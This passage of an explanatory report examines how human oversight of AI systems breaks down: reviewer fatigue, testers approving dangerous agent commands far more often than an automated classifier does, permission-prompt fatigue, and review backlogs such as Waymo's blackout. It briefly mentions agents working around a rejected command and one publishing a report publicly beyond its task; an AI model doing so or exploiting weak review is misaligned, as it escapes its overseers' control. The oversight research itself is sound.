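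Zhang and colleagues compared FALCON with four earlier methods on four image collections, averaging accuracy over different splits of the work between person and AI. FALCON scored 0.9 to 3.0 percentage points higher than the best earlier method. On one collection, they also varied how fast the person tired and trained each method on the same fatigue pattern it was tested on. FALCON led by 0.8 points when the person hardly tired, 3.8 points with normal fatigue and 5.0 points with rapid fatigue.

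Planning for fatigue is therefore most useful when people tire quickly, and there is some evidence that they don't. Zhang and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists' recall, the share of abnormal cases they caught, fell from 78% to 66% over 100 mammogram readings. FALCON still did best with a simulated person who declined at this rate, but Turan's reviewer loses the same 12 points in six reviews. If reviewers of AI actions declined as slowly as the radiologists, an extra action would need to be only about 15% as likely to be dangerous as the ones after it to be worth escalating, instead of 80%. Escalating nearly everything might then be the safer policy again, if there were enough reviewers.

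FALCON counts cases but doesn't check how well the person is doing. Mou and colleagues' system also uses the person's recent results, when feedback shows whether the person was right. In their main test, it labelled images with the help of a simulated person whose accuracy followed that of one of three real online workers. It was right 0.9 to 3.3 percentage points more often than a system that didn't account for time. When Mou and colleagues replayed the workers' actual answers, the gains were 0.8 to 3.8 points, although the smallest could be due to chance. With an invented expert, the system also improved hate speech detection by 0.9 to 1.4 points.

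Most of the improvement on images came from learning in advance when the person's accuracy tended to drop. Removing information about recent results reduced the improvement by at most 0.36 points. That information helped by up to 0.58 points when accuracy dropped at an unexpected time.

Both teams simulated their experts. Among 2,571 online workers who each labelled 200 images, Mou and colleagues found only 18 whose accuracy fell by more than ten points between the first and second half, which suggests that large declines are unusual. They picked their three experts from those 18. For a test on chest X-rays, they took the pattern of decline from a study of trainee radiologists, but the realistic range was too small to change which cases the system should hand over, so they exaggerated it and described the result as a stress test.

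A system like this also needs feedback on whether the person was right. A hospital may get that from later tests, but after someone approves an agent's action, often nobody checks unless something visibly breaks. If the system stops consulting a tired person, it also can't detect when they have recovered, so Mou and colleagues suggest still handing them an occasional case.

### What 1,053 testers did with a dangerous command

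In August 2026, Anthropic published a study of how people respond to an agent's permission requests. Auto mode, which checks the agent's actions automatically, was then becoming the default. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving the command had no effect. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not which behaviour it measured.

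The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier stopped 937 of them, or 89%. The software developer Simon Willison pointed out that it would still have let 11% through. Testers stopped about 17% of commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier did equally well throughout a session.

Claude Code's users reject 3% of permission prompts in general. By the end, testers were rejecting dangerous commands barely more often than that, so a person who had stopped reading the prompts might reject almost as many of these commands.

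The testers would also have added very little as a second check. They caught only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so the two together would have stopped 89.6%. If their misses had been unrelated to the classifier's, the testers would have caught about 16, which suggests that the commands the classifier missed were harder for people too.

These results don't fit Turan's simulation, in which the reviewer starts out catching 100% of dangerous actions and never catches less than 20%. The testers started at about 17%. Turan acknowledges that real reviewers make mistakes even when fresh, so the simulation probably understates how many dangerous actions get through. A fall from 17% to 5% is nearly as steep in proportion as one from 100% to 20%, so a moderate number of escalations might still work better than a very large one, but the difference would be much smaller. If 100 dangerous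 actions reached reviewers who stayed as alert as the testers were early on, the reviewers would stop 17 instead of 5, and 83 would still go ahead.

People may have been more careless in the test environment than they would be with a project they had spent months on, since the code was not their own and they had little to lose from a destructive command. But people who know they are being evaluated may also be more careful than usual.

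The decline from 17% to 5% is harder to interpret. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people, not the same people before and after they tired. Testers with long sessions may have differed from those with short ones, and someone who reads every prompt may get through fewer of them. Suppose 17% of the testers read everything and always caught the command, while the others read nothing. If the careful testers made up only 5% of those who reached 50 prompts, the rate would fall from 17% to 5% without anyone getting tired.

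Even if individual testers did get worse, tiredness may not be the reason. After 50 harmless prompts, even a well-rested person has good reason to expect the next one to be harmless. Nurses' slow responses to unreliable monitors fitted this kind of learned distrust better than fatigue.

Anthropic's commercial interest in auto mode is another reason for caution. The commands were also clearly dangerous, which probably made them easier for the classifier to catch. In the company's March tests, it missed 17% of the real actions that exceeded what users wanted, compared with 11% here. Still, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is so large that these weaknesses probably don't explain most of it. The exact rate at which people got worse is much less certain.

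### Why people reject plans but approve commands

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but 3% of single permission prompts, so many of them are evidently willing to disagree with the AI. A plan describes in ordinary language what the agent intends to do, and it usually arrives before the work begins, when the user is still thinking about the goal. A request to approve a command may arrive while the user is in the middle of something else, after dozens of similar requests.

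Commands can also be hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files. In 31 of them, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. A request to run a setup script, for example, looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run. In 80 reports, including some of those 31, the user had chosen to approve everything automatically, often because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session.

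Similarly, 62% of Claude Code users have at some point turned off the permission checks or told the program not to ask again about shell commands, according to Anthropic. The 3% rejection rate therefore applies only to the prompts that people still see. Users may have switched off the prompts that bothered them most, so the remaining ones could be more or less dangerous than average.

However, the rejection rates for plans and commands measure different kinds of disagreement. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They recommend that permission systems distinguish between rejecting one action and rejecting a whole approach. Rejecting a plan rules out the whole approach, but the agent may respond to a rejected command by looking for another way to do the same thing, since only one step was blocked.

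Salerno and colleagues found that how closely people check an agent's actions depends on how much they trust the agent, how important the task is and how much time they have. They also warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue instead of a lasting preference.

Reviewing plans instead of commands would probably make better use of people's attention, but a plan can't include every command the agent will later need. In the earlier case, where an agent failed to upload a report and then tried to publish it on a public site, the user could have read the original plan carefully and still not have foreseen the danger.

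### Fewer requests or better ones

If people miss most dangerous actions even when fresh, giving them better information may help more than giving them fewer requests. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to each judge an agent's 12 requests, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, the user had told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent asked to send a file built from the full invoices. The recipient and file name looked fine, and a reviewer could spot the problem only by connecting the request with the earlier steps.

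Hossain and colleagues tested four displays, each with 20 volunteers.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
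| The same facts, with the combined effect spelled out | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Spelling out the combined effect may have helped further, but the difference from the plain log could be due to chance. The better displays also made people slightly more likely to refuse safe requests. The best display doubled the time per decision, so an organisation that adopted it would need about twice as many reviewers for the same number of requests.

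Even with only a short description, these volunteers stopped 45% of the unsafe requests, over three times the rate among Anthropic's testers. The volunteers had nothing else to do, and half of the requests they saw were unsafe. The testers saw one dangerous command among many harmless ones while coding, which is closer to how people supervise an agent.

In another experiment, people who saw fewer requests did not judge them better. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to approve every action stopped 59.6% of those seven. In a second group, a model approved eight of the acceptable actions by itself, so people saw ten prompts instead of 18, and they stopped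 53.9% of the seven.

A third group wrote rules in advance for actions such as spending money or deleting files. Most of these rules required the agent to ask, so people still had to decide later. Each person saw about 11 prompts. The group stopped only about 40% of the actions that went too far, mostly because people approved the rest when asked.

We can't learn much about fatigue from Yan's experiment, because people who saw all 18 prompts spent less than two and a half minutes on them. The results do suggest that showing people fewer prompts won't automatically make them check the remaining ones more carefully. Some of the approvals were probably deliberate. Of the people who saw every prompt, 88% let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked it to do but few would mind.

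### Setting a limit on reviews

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends that organisations set a maximum sustainable number of reviews per person. The limit would depend on the risk level and the length of time. Organisations would track approvals per hour, the time reviewers spend on each request and the share of planted errors they catch. When the load exceeded the limit, organisations would have to slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or bring in more reviewers.

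Neither Reid and colleagues nor the other research gives a number. Turan's capacities of 10, 25 and 50 are assumptions, and Anthropic's testers did badly from the start. The right limit probably also varies with the work, since a nurse who spends six minutes on a message has a very different task from a programmer who approves a command in a few seconds.

An organisation could estimate its own limit by comparing what reviewers catch under their normal load with what they catch when they have plenty of time, as Reid and colleagues suggest. The message service could plant one test hazard near the start of every shift and another near the end. To distinguish a catch rate of 17% from one of 5%, it would need roughly 105 test hazards at each point, which would take five weeks at three shifts a day. Every reviewer would face both, so the service wouldn't mistake a difference between careful and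 hasty reviewers for fatigue. It could then shorten some shifts to see whether the catch rate near the end improved.

If the tests led the service to limit each reviewer to 25 reviews per shift, its 240 escalations a day would require ten reviewers instead of three. A software company that reached its limit could pause some agents until the next morning. The message service can't ask patients to stop writing, so if escalations suddenly rose, it would have to find more reviewers within the hour.

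## Whether enough people are free when many cases stop at once

A reviewer who can check 25 cases in a shift can't keep up if all 25 arrive in the same ten minutes. Suppose the patient-message service has two reviewers on duty. At six minutes a case, together they can handle 20 an hour, and the AI normally escalates ten an hour. At that rate, the service has twice the staff it needs.

### Why staffing for the average fails

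Some cases wait even on an ordinary day, because they sometimes arrive close together. If cases arrive at random and handling times vary randomly around six minutes (strictly, if they follow an exponential distribution), the average wait before a reviewer starts on a case is

6*u*² / (1 − *u*²) minutes,

where *u* is the share of the time that the two reviewers are busy.

| Escalations an hour | Share of time reviewers are busy | Average wait |
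|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 2 minutes |
| 15 | 75% | 8 minutes |
| 18 | 90% | 26 minutes |
| 19 | 95% | 56 minutes |

Going from 10 cases an hour to 18 adds 80% to the work but makes the wait about thirteen times as long. A manager who cuts spare capacity because the reviewers are idle half the time may not expect the wait to grow that much.

A short fault can leave reviewers with a long backlog. Suppose they can handle 20 cases an hour and normally receive ten, but a fault raises escalations to 100 an hour for three hours. The queue grows by 80 cases an hour, so 240 are waiting when the fault ends. If the reviewers take them in order, the last one waits 12 hours. Once arrivals return to ten an hour, the reviewers can reduce the backlog by only ten cases an hour, so clearing it takes 24 hours. If the normal load were 18 an hour, it would take five days.

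The yearly average would barely show the problem, because one such fault a month adds 3,240 cases a year and raises the average only from 10 an hour to about 10.4.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo had designed its robotaxis to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but a car could also ask a remote human assistant to confirm that it should go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the company had introduced these checks as a precaution in its early days. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but so many asked for confirmation at about the same time that requests backed up and some cars stood in the road until somebody answered.

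Waymo (2026) gave a timeline to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates its passenger service. Some signals had failed by noon, but requests rose far above normal only at about 5 p.m. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 and tried to park its cars or return them to its depots. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. The count includes stops for other reasons, such as ordinary congestion, so it overstates how often cars waited at dark signals.

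*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) identified 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. One ambulance arrived 40 minutes late after a stopped Waymo car blocked its way, and a public transit vehicle was delayed 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, including one call that lasted 53 minutes, and spent most of those calls on hold.

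Suspending the service didn't end the trouble quickly, because the cars were still on the streets. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m. Waymo told the commission that its cars had no notable difficulty with dark signals in the first hours, but firefighters who reached the burning substation at about 2:20 p.m. had to move a Waymo car that was blocking traffic.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, told Fortune that the software in Waymo's cars did not appear to have failed. He called the stoppage an "operational management failure" because Waymo couldn't deal with so many cars needing help at once. He argued that it should have suspended service as soon as its cars had problems. In Smart Cities Dive (2025), he also described the failure as entirely foreseeable.

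The available figures support Koopman's diagnosis. The 7,000 crossings would average about 640 an hour if spread evenly over the eleven hours. Even if every crossing had taken a minute of an assistant's time, eleven people could have kept up. Either the requests were tightly bunched, or they took much longer than a minute, or Waymo managed the queue badly.

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith speculates that the last of these may be one cause. Smith has seen companies in the industry with inadequate systems for sorting and assigning requests when there are more requests than assistants, which could make delays keep growing. Some of the stopped cars were also blocking other Waymo cars. An assistant who answers requests in order of arrival may clear a car that still can't move because the car in front is also waiting for an answer.

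### How many assistants are on duty

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars. The figure dates from February 2026, so Waymo may have had more or fewer on duty during the blackout.

Whether 70 is enough depends on how often the cars request help and how long each answer takes. All seven American companies investigated in *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, refused to disclose how often their assistants step in. At a city hearing in March, Waymo's managers apologised for the disruption but declined to give the ratio of remote operators to the operating fleet or say when the company would have more capacity to respond, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority.

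The total of 70 also combines people with different powers. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that only Waymo's Event Response Team, based in the United States, could move a stopped vehicle. The other assistants give advice, which the car may reject. Most of the 70 therefore could not have moved a car out of an ambulance's way.

### What regulators did

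California's regulators have tightened some of the relevant rules, but they did not publish conclusions about the blackout when they did so. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced the main changes in April. Companies must answer first responders' calls within 30 seconds. When local officials close off an emergency area, companies must direct their cars to leave it within two minutes. They must also report cars that become immobilised, and the department can limit the size of a fleet when public safety requires it. Some provisions took effect immediately, and the rest take effect later.

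The 30-second rule addresses the hotline calls directly, but answering a call quickly doesn't get the car moved. The announcement mentions training and licensing standards for remote assistants but no minimum number of them.

San Francisco's transportation agency, SFMTA, had asked the state to require emergency plans that match the size of each fleet, take account of how companies performed in real emergencies, and are tested in joint exercises with the city. Waymo replied to the California Public Utilities Commission that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue for the commission's rulemaking. The commission's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a proposal from September, covers matters such as permits and airports. None of its findings concerns the blackout, although the wider proceeding remains open.

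### More stoppages in 2026

The largest similar stoppage of 2026, which had a different cause, came on 31 March, when more than a hundred robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu froze in Wuhan, some on elevated roads. Passengers were trapped for up to two hours, according to Gioino (2026). Local police suspected a system failure, as *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) reports. Nobody has described a backlog of requests as the cause, but people were in short supply afterwards. One passenger said it took half an hour to reach customer support (ForkLog, 2026). China then suspended new licences for vehicles of this kind, according to Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026).

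San Francisco had two further episodes. On 4 July, dozens of Waymo cars stalled in gridlock after a fireworks show, and crews had to tow several that ran out of charge, according to Popa (2026, *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*). On 18 November, several cars got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams, and Campbell (2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*) reports that Waymo paused the service. None of these three events involved dark traffic lights, so a remedy designed for blackouts would have helped little.

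### The hospital that paused its sepsis alerts

Hospitals faced a comparable surge when COVID-19 arrived. Epic, whose electronic records many American hospitals use, supplies a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection for which early treatment matters. The model can alert staff when a score passes a threshold.

Staff already had many alerts to check for the number of sepsis cases the model caught. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan in 2018 and 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them. The model flagged 6,971 stays, or 18%, but only 843 of those involved sepsis. About seven in eight flags were false, and the model missed two thirds of the sepsis cases.

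They also found that, 63% of the time, the model gave a higher score to a patient with sepsis than to one without. Guessing would achieve 50%, and Epic had reported between 76% and 83%.

*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2021) counted sepsis alerts as the first wave began. Total alerts across the 24 hospitals rose by 43%, from 953 a day to 1,363, even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The average hospital went from about 40 alerts a day to 57. The share of patients who triggered an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%.

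Some of the added alerts were probably correct, since severe COVID-19 can lead to sepsis. Hospitals had also cancelled planned operations, so the patients who remained were sicker on average. But even a correct alert takes up a nurse's time, and it may add nothing if the nurse already knows the patient is very ill.

In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital paused the alerts because of their volume. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, attribute the decision to spurious alerts caused by the change in patients.

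Halting the sepsis model gave staff less to do, whereas halting the message AI would give them far more. Doctors and nurses had already been looking for sepsis themselves. In the earlier Michigan test, only 183 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis were both flagged by the model and not given timely antibiotics. Those are the patients an alert could most plausibly have helped, so pausing the model probably did some harm, but not much. The choice would have been much harder for a hospital that depended on the model to find sepsis.

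### One event behind many pauses

In the blackout and the pandemic, a single event set off many safeguards at once. Staffing plans can fall far short if they treat each case as independent. Suppose 800 cars each need help 1% of the time, at unrelated times. On average eight need help at once, and more than 20 do only about 0.01% of the time, so 20 assistants are nearly always enough. If a shared event instead stops all 800 cars together 1% of the time, the average is still eight, but the company needs 800 assistants for about 88 hours a year.

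Real fleets fall somewhere between the two, and a company can't tell where from past averages. It could run for years with only unrelated requests and conclude that 20 assistants are enough.

The same event can also occupy the people who are meant to respond. On the day of the blackout, San Francisco's emergency line received 3,978 calls, about 40% more than usual, and calls for the fire department rose by 58%. Most of the calls had nothing to do with Waymo. Firefighters had other work, such as freeing people from lifts, and every Waymo car they had to move took time from it. Waymo's own facilities in the city also lost power. In hospitals, the staff who received additional sepsis alerts were also preparing for the pandemic.

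Losing even one reviewer could leave the message service unable to reduce a backlog. Suppose an outbreak of illness raises escalations to 100 an hour for three hours, and one of the two reviewers has to help on a busy ward. The other handles ten cases an hour, so the backlog reaches 270. Escalations then fall to ten an hour, which takes up all of the remaining reviewer's time, so the backlog doesn't shrink until the first reviewer returns.

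Waymo's remote assistants work in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, so a blackout in San Francisco doesn't take them off duty. A shared pool of assistants can also concentrate on whichever city is in trouble. This helps much less if a faulty software update stops cars in every city, because every city then needs assistants at once. Hospitals that plan to divert patients to their neighbours face the same problem if one failure affects them all.

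### Reserve staff

The most direct remedy is to call in more people. The table compares ways the message service could respond to the three-hour fault, assuming a normal load of ten escalations an hour.

| Response | Largest backlog | Time to clear it after the fault ends |
|---|---|---|
| Two reviewers, no help | 240 | 24 hours |
| Four reviewers on duty at all times | 180 | 6 hours |
| Two reviewers, joined by ten more after an hour | 80 | 22 minutes |

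Doubling the permanent staff to four reviewers reduces the largest backlog by only a quarter, and they would be idle three quarters of the time on normal days. Ten extra people who arrive within the hour are far more effective, and each would work only about two hours and twenty minutes. But somebody has to pay them to be on call all year, day and night, and they need to know the job. Waymo requires remote assistants to have a driving licence and pass background checks and drug tests, so it can't recruit them during a blackout.

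Waymo told the commission that it has incident managers on duty around the clock and more than 100 specialists available for its most serious incidents. These staff can coordinate a response, but Waymo doesn't describe them as a reserve of remote assistants. Missy Cummings of George Mason University argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the outage shows a need to regulate how companies use remote assistance. Regulators could set a rule on reserves, but they would first need data on how often vehicles request help, which companies withhold.

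### Ranking cases by urgency

Ranking cases by urgency doesn't reduce the backlog, but it changes which cases wait. If 7.6 of the 100 escalations an hour are urgent and reviewers always take those first, an urgent case waits about five minutes on average, even while hundreds of others pile up. The two reviewers can do this without help.

Ranking cases by urgency works only if the system has already flagged the urgent ones. If two reviewers have to find them by looking at each of 100 cases for a minute, that takes 100 of the 120 minutes they have between them each hour and leaves time to handle about three cases. The two reviewers can handle only 20 cases an hour, so ranking also fails if more than that are urgent, which is quite possible when the fault affects messages about chest pain.

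Calls to Waymo's hotline suggest that prioritising urgent cases can take little staff time when those cases are easy to recognise. San Francisco's dispatchers made 31 calls in about five hours, totalling two hours and 36 minutes. One person reserved for those calls would have been busy about half the time, even counting the minutes on hold. Other callers may also have used the line, and clearing a street takes more than answering a call, but keeping someone free for ambulances and fire engines would still have required very little extra staffing. According to SFCTA, Waymo has since given its hotline staff more training and set up a form of triage for operational problems.

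### Stopping sooner

Koopman's proposal to suspend service at the first sign of trouble reduces the number of cars that can get stuck. Waymo seems to have done something like this in the November storm. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026) reports that the company tracked the storm in advance, reduced its fleet, and paused service at about 11 a.m. Some cars still got stuck. A flood and a blackout are too different to compare fairly, but when a storm is forecast, a company can act before the requests begin.

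Early suspension suits a taxi service, whose passengers usually have other ways to travel, but not the message service, where much of the work can't wait.

### Letting the AI decide more alone

Waymo's main remedy was to reduce requests from its cars by marking an area as blacked out, which gives the cars there more context. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals also alerts staff, so they can act sooner. In effect, one decision about the whole area replaces hundreds of confirmations. This needs no additional assistants and still works if the fleet doubles.

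The risk is that some of those confirmations were preventing crashes. The 7,000 crossings are encouraging, but Waymo hasn't published how many involved a person's approval. Even if the cars had made all of them unaided and without a crash, the true crash rate could still be as high as about one in 2,300, or three crashes in a similar blackout. But human confirmation can also be wrong. Markey's report cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a stopped school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. A hurried assistant with a long queue may well make more such mistakes, even without fatigue.

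The message service could also settle similar cases together. Suppose the fault makes the AI hold every message that mentions a newly renamed drug. A reviewer who recognises the pattern could approve one rule for all of them. If the rule covered nine in ten of the extra cases, escalations would fall from 100 an hour to 19, which two reviewers could just about handle. Over three hours, 243 messages would go through without anyone reading them.

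A wrong rule would then affect all 243 messages. The service could limit this risk by having reviewers read a random 20 of them, about an hour's work for two people. If the rule were wrong for one message in ten, the sample would have an 88% chance of including at least one error.

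## How hospitals cope when their computer systems fail

The San Francisco stoppage was over within a day. Hospitals have worked without their computers for several days at a time, and occasionally for weeks, so they offer better evidence on how long people can stand in for a system. Healthcare Dive reports that 59% of hospitals in a US government survey had an unplanned outage of their electronic records in 2014, and that about a quarter of those, or roughly one in seven overall, delayed patients' care.

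The studies find more harm in longer outages. But most of the long outages followed cyberattacks, which can disable phones and scanners as well as records systems, so it is hard to tell how much of the harm comes from how long the outage lasted.

### Outages of a few hours

*Clinical impact of intraoperative electronic health record downtime on surgical patients* (Harrison, Siwani and Pickering, 2019) compared adults who had surgery during records system outages of more than an hour with other surgical patients over six years. Patients who had surgery during an outage spent 10% longer in the operating room (95% confidence interval 8% to 12%) and 4% longer in hospital afterwards (1% to 8%), according to the review *Effects of Electronic Health Record Implementation and Barriers to Adoption and Use*. For a three-hour operation and a five-day stay, that would mean about 18 extra minutes in the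 operating room and nearly five extra hours in hospital.

Harrison and colleagues found no significant link between outages and death within 30 days. This is mildly reassuring, though a small rise in deaths would be hard to detect. Outages may not explain all of the increase in operating times. A six-hour operation is more likely than a one-hour operation to overlap with an outage, so the exposed group could contain more long operations even if outages slowed nobody down.

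Short outages slow work largely because people have to wait for one another. *Strategy for scheduled downtime of hospital information system utilizing third-party applications* reports that even in the quiet night-time shutdown described earlier, an average prescription took 19 minutes, including about 15 for a nurse to confirm it and the receiving department then to verify it.

### What goes wrong first

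The first problems tend to be in identifying patients, tracking test orders and getting results. Much of the evidence comes from safety reports, which staff file after a mistake or a near miss. *What Goes Up, Must Come Down*, which describes how a Sydney health district handles downtime, cites an American analysis of 80,381 such reports from a three-year period, 76 of which explicitly described a safety event linked to downtime. Of these, 37 concerned laboratory orders or results and 11 medication. Mistakes in identifying patients and in passing on clinical information were common.

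In 35 of the 76 cases, or 46%, the hospital had no downtime procedure or staff didn't follow it. In another 21, something still went wrong even though staff carried out the procedure successfully.

Even if about half of safety reports describe a departure from downtime procedures, staff may still follow the procedures most of the time. Suppose they follow the procedure for 900 of 1,000 tasks, and 1% of those tasks lead to a report. They depart from it for the other 100, and 10% of those lead to a report. The hospital would then receive nine reports about tasks where staff followed the procedure and ten about tasks where they didn't.

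Staff report some kinds of incident much more often than others, so 76 downtime reports out of 80,381 don't show that downtime causes about one incident in a thousand. In *Patient safety incidents associated with EMR use*, a survey of Swiss physicians, 70.5% of incidents involving system reliability were reported through formal channels, but only 36.9% of patient identification errors were. If the two were equally common, official records would show almost twice as many reliability problems as identification errors. Identification errors during downtime may therefore be even more common than they appear in the American reports.

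Identification fails early because the computer normally attaches the patient's name and number to every order. On paper, staff have to write them on both the form and the blood sample, and laboratory staff have to match the two. The Sydney district keeps an offline index so that staff can check whether an arriving patient has been there before. A patient who isn't in the index gets a temporary number, which somebody presumably has to link to the right record later.

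Backups can also fail before anyone needs them. Each clinical area in the Sydney district has a computer that holds the last seven days of data on current patients. About once a week, one of these computers fails to update, so staff check them every day. A separate web page shows patients' scans during downtime, but it needs the hospital network, and the district has no ready substitute if the network is down too.

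### Four days in a hospital laboratory

*Continuing Patient Care during Electronic Health Record Downtime* (2019) is the study closest to a halt of an automated system. It covers a 300-bed hospital on the American East Coast that was hit in 2016 by ransomware, malicious software that locks computers until the victim pays. All the hospital's systems were off for about 48 hours, and staff restored them one at a time over the next 48. The study compares how long the laboratory took to process the emergency department's tests during the attack and in the same period a year earlier.

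The study's headline result, which other researchers have repeated, is that downtime delayed test results by an average of 62%, or 20 minutes. The 62% figure covers only the 11 types of test that became slower. Four others appeared to become faster, and the average across all 15 is about 39%. Among the slower tests, a common blood count took about a third longer, and troponin, a test for heart attacks, took twice as long.

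Even that figure comes from comparing a handful of paper records with hundreds of normal tests, and it leaves out part of the delay. Staff were supposed to write down when they reported each result to a doctor, but they rarely did, so the researchers could measure only the time until the laboratory finished the test. The 17 people interviewed, some of whom worked at a second hospital in the same network, described delays of several hours. The second hospital's paper records were too incomplete to analyse.

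Much of the evidence about the outage's effects is missing because the computers that failed normally record the times. The surviving records may also come from calmer hours, because overwhelmed people are the least likely to fill in a form. If so, the actual delay was longer than the measured one.

The interviews help explain why the laboratory fell behind. It can process about 6,000 tests an hour, and normally only 15% of them, or 900, need a person. Without automation, all 6,000 would. The researchers concluded that no hospital could employ enough people to process that many tests by hand, and that the laboratory might not have room for them. But doctors and nurses kept ordering tests as usual because they didn't know how much of the laboratory's work had become manual.

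Interviewees recommended telling every department about the outage and cutting the number of orders. In a full halt, the patient-message service could similarly put a notice on its website asking patients to phone about urgent problems and save other questions for the next day. This would take almost no effort and would reduce the load on the hundred people in the fallback, although some patients wouldn't see the notice and others would misjudge their symptoms.

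### One outage in three emergency departments

In November 2017 a Swedish county with 457,000 inhabitants planned to shut down its records system for 44 hours to install an update. The new version failed because the servers couldn't handle it, extending the total downtime to 96 hours. Researchers happened to be surveying emergency staff about their workload at the time, so *Emergency Department Workload and Crowding During a Major Electronic Health Record Breakdown* has figures from before, during and after the outage.

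The three departments lost the same system but had different ways of keeping track of patients.

| Emergency department | Substitute for the electronic patient list | Extra staff | Median stay, normally and in downtime | Patients per bed, normally and in downtime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linköping, university hospital | Shared digital list | A team of three | 3 h 56 min, 4 h 15 min | 0.42, 0.48 |
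| Norrköping, urban hospital | None | One doctor in the daytime | 3 h 34 min, 4 h 50 min | 0.71, 1.59 |
| Motala, small rural hospital | Whiteboard | One doctor for triage in the daytime | 2 h 47 min, 2 h 51 min | 0.45, 0.47 |

Patients stayed 76 minutes longer in Norrköping and 19 minutes longer in Linköping. In Motala, the difference could easily be due to chance. Of these three results, *What Goes Up, Must Come Down* mentions only the one from Norrköping. The number of arrivals and the share of patients admitted to a ward didn't change noticeably at any of the three hospitals.

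Staff had to work harder to cope. The share of staff ratings that indicated a high workload rose by 10 percentage points in Linköping (confidence interval 3 to 17) and by 18 points in Motala (8 to 28). Motala kept its patients moving, but waiting times alone would not have shown the strain on its staff. Norrköping, probably the worst affected department, was too busy to collect any ratings.

The whiteboard and the digital list may well have helped, but three departments are too few to prove it, and the departments differed in size, layout and extra staff. Staff can see most of a small department like Motala's at a glance, for example. All three had just practised working without the system during the planned part of the outage, so an unprepared hospital might do worse.

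Norrköping's figures are also not quite consistent. The average number of patients in a department equals the number who arrive per hour multiplied by their average stay in hours. With 29 beds and 1.59 patients per bed, Norrköping had about 46 patients at a time. It received 409 patients in 96 hours, or 4.3 an hour, so the average stay would have to be nearly 11 hours, but the median was under five. Either some patients stayed an extremely long time, or staff recorded some departures late or wrongly when they later copied the paper notes into the computer. The researchers warn of copying errors. The same calculation gives sensible results for the other two departments.

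### Ransomware and deaths

For outages that last days or weeks, the best evidence on patients' survival comes from *Hacked to Pieces* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026). The paper links a database of ransomware attacks on American hospitals to claims from Medicare, the public insurance mainly for people over 65. In an earlier version, McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay counted 74 attacks on 163 hospitals between 2016 and 2021.

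Hospitals turn many patients away during an attack, so the ones who still come may be sicker or healthier than usual. The researchers got around this by looking at patients who were already in hospital when the attack began. This creates another problem, since people with long stays are more likely to be in hospital on any given day, and they tend to be sicker. To correct for it, the researchers calculated

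(*A*₁ − *A*₀) − (*C*₁ − *C*₀),

where *A* is the share of patients who died in attacked hospitals and *C* is the share in comparison hospitals. The subscript 1 marks patients who were in hospital on the day of the attack, and 0 marks patients who had left in the five weeks before. The comparison hospitals have the same surplus of sicker patients on that day, so subtracting their difference should leave the effect of the attack. The researchers also adjusted for age, chronic illness and the type of treatment, among other things.

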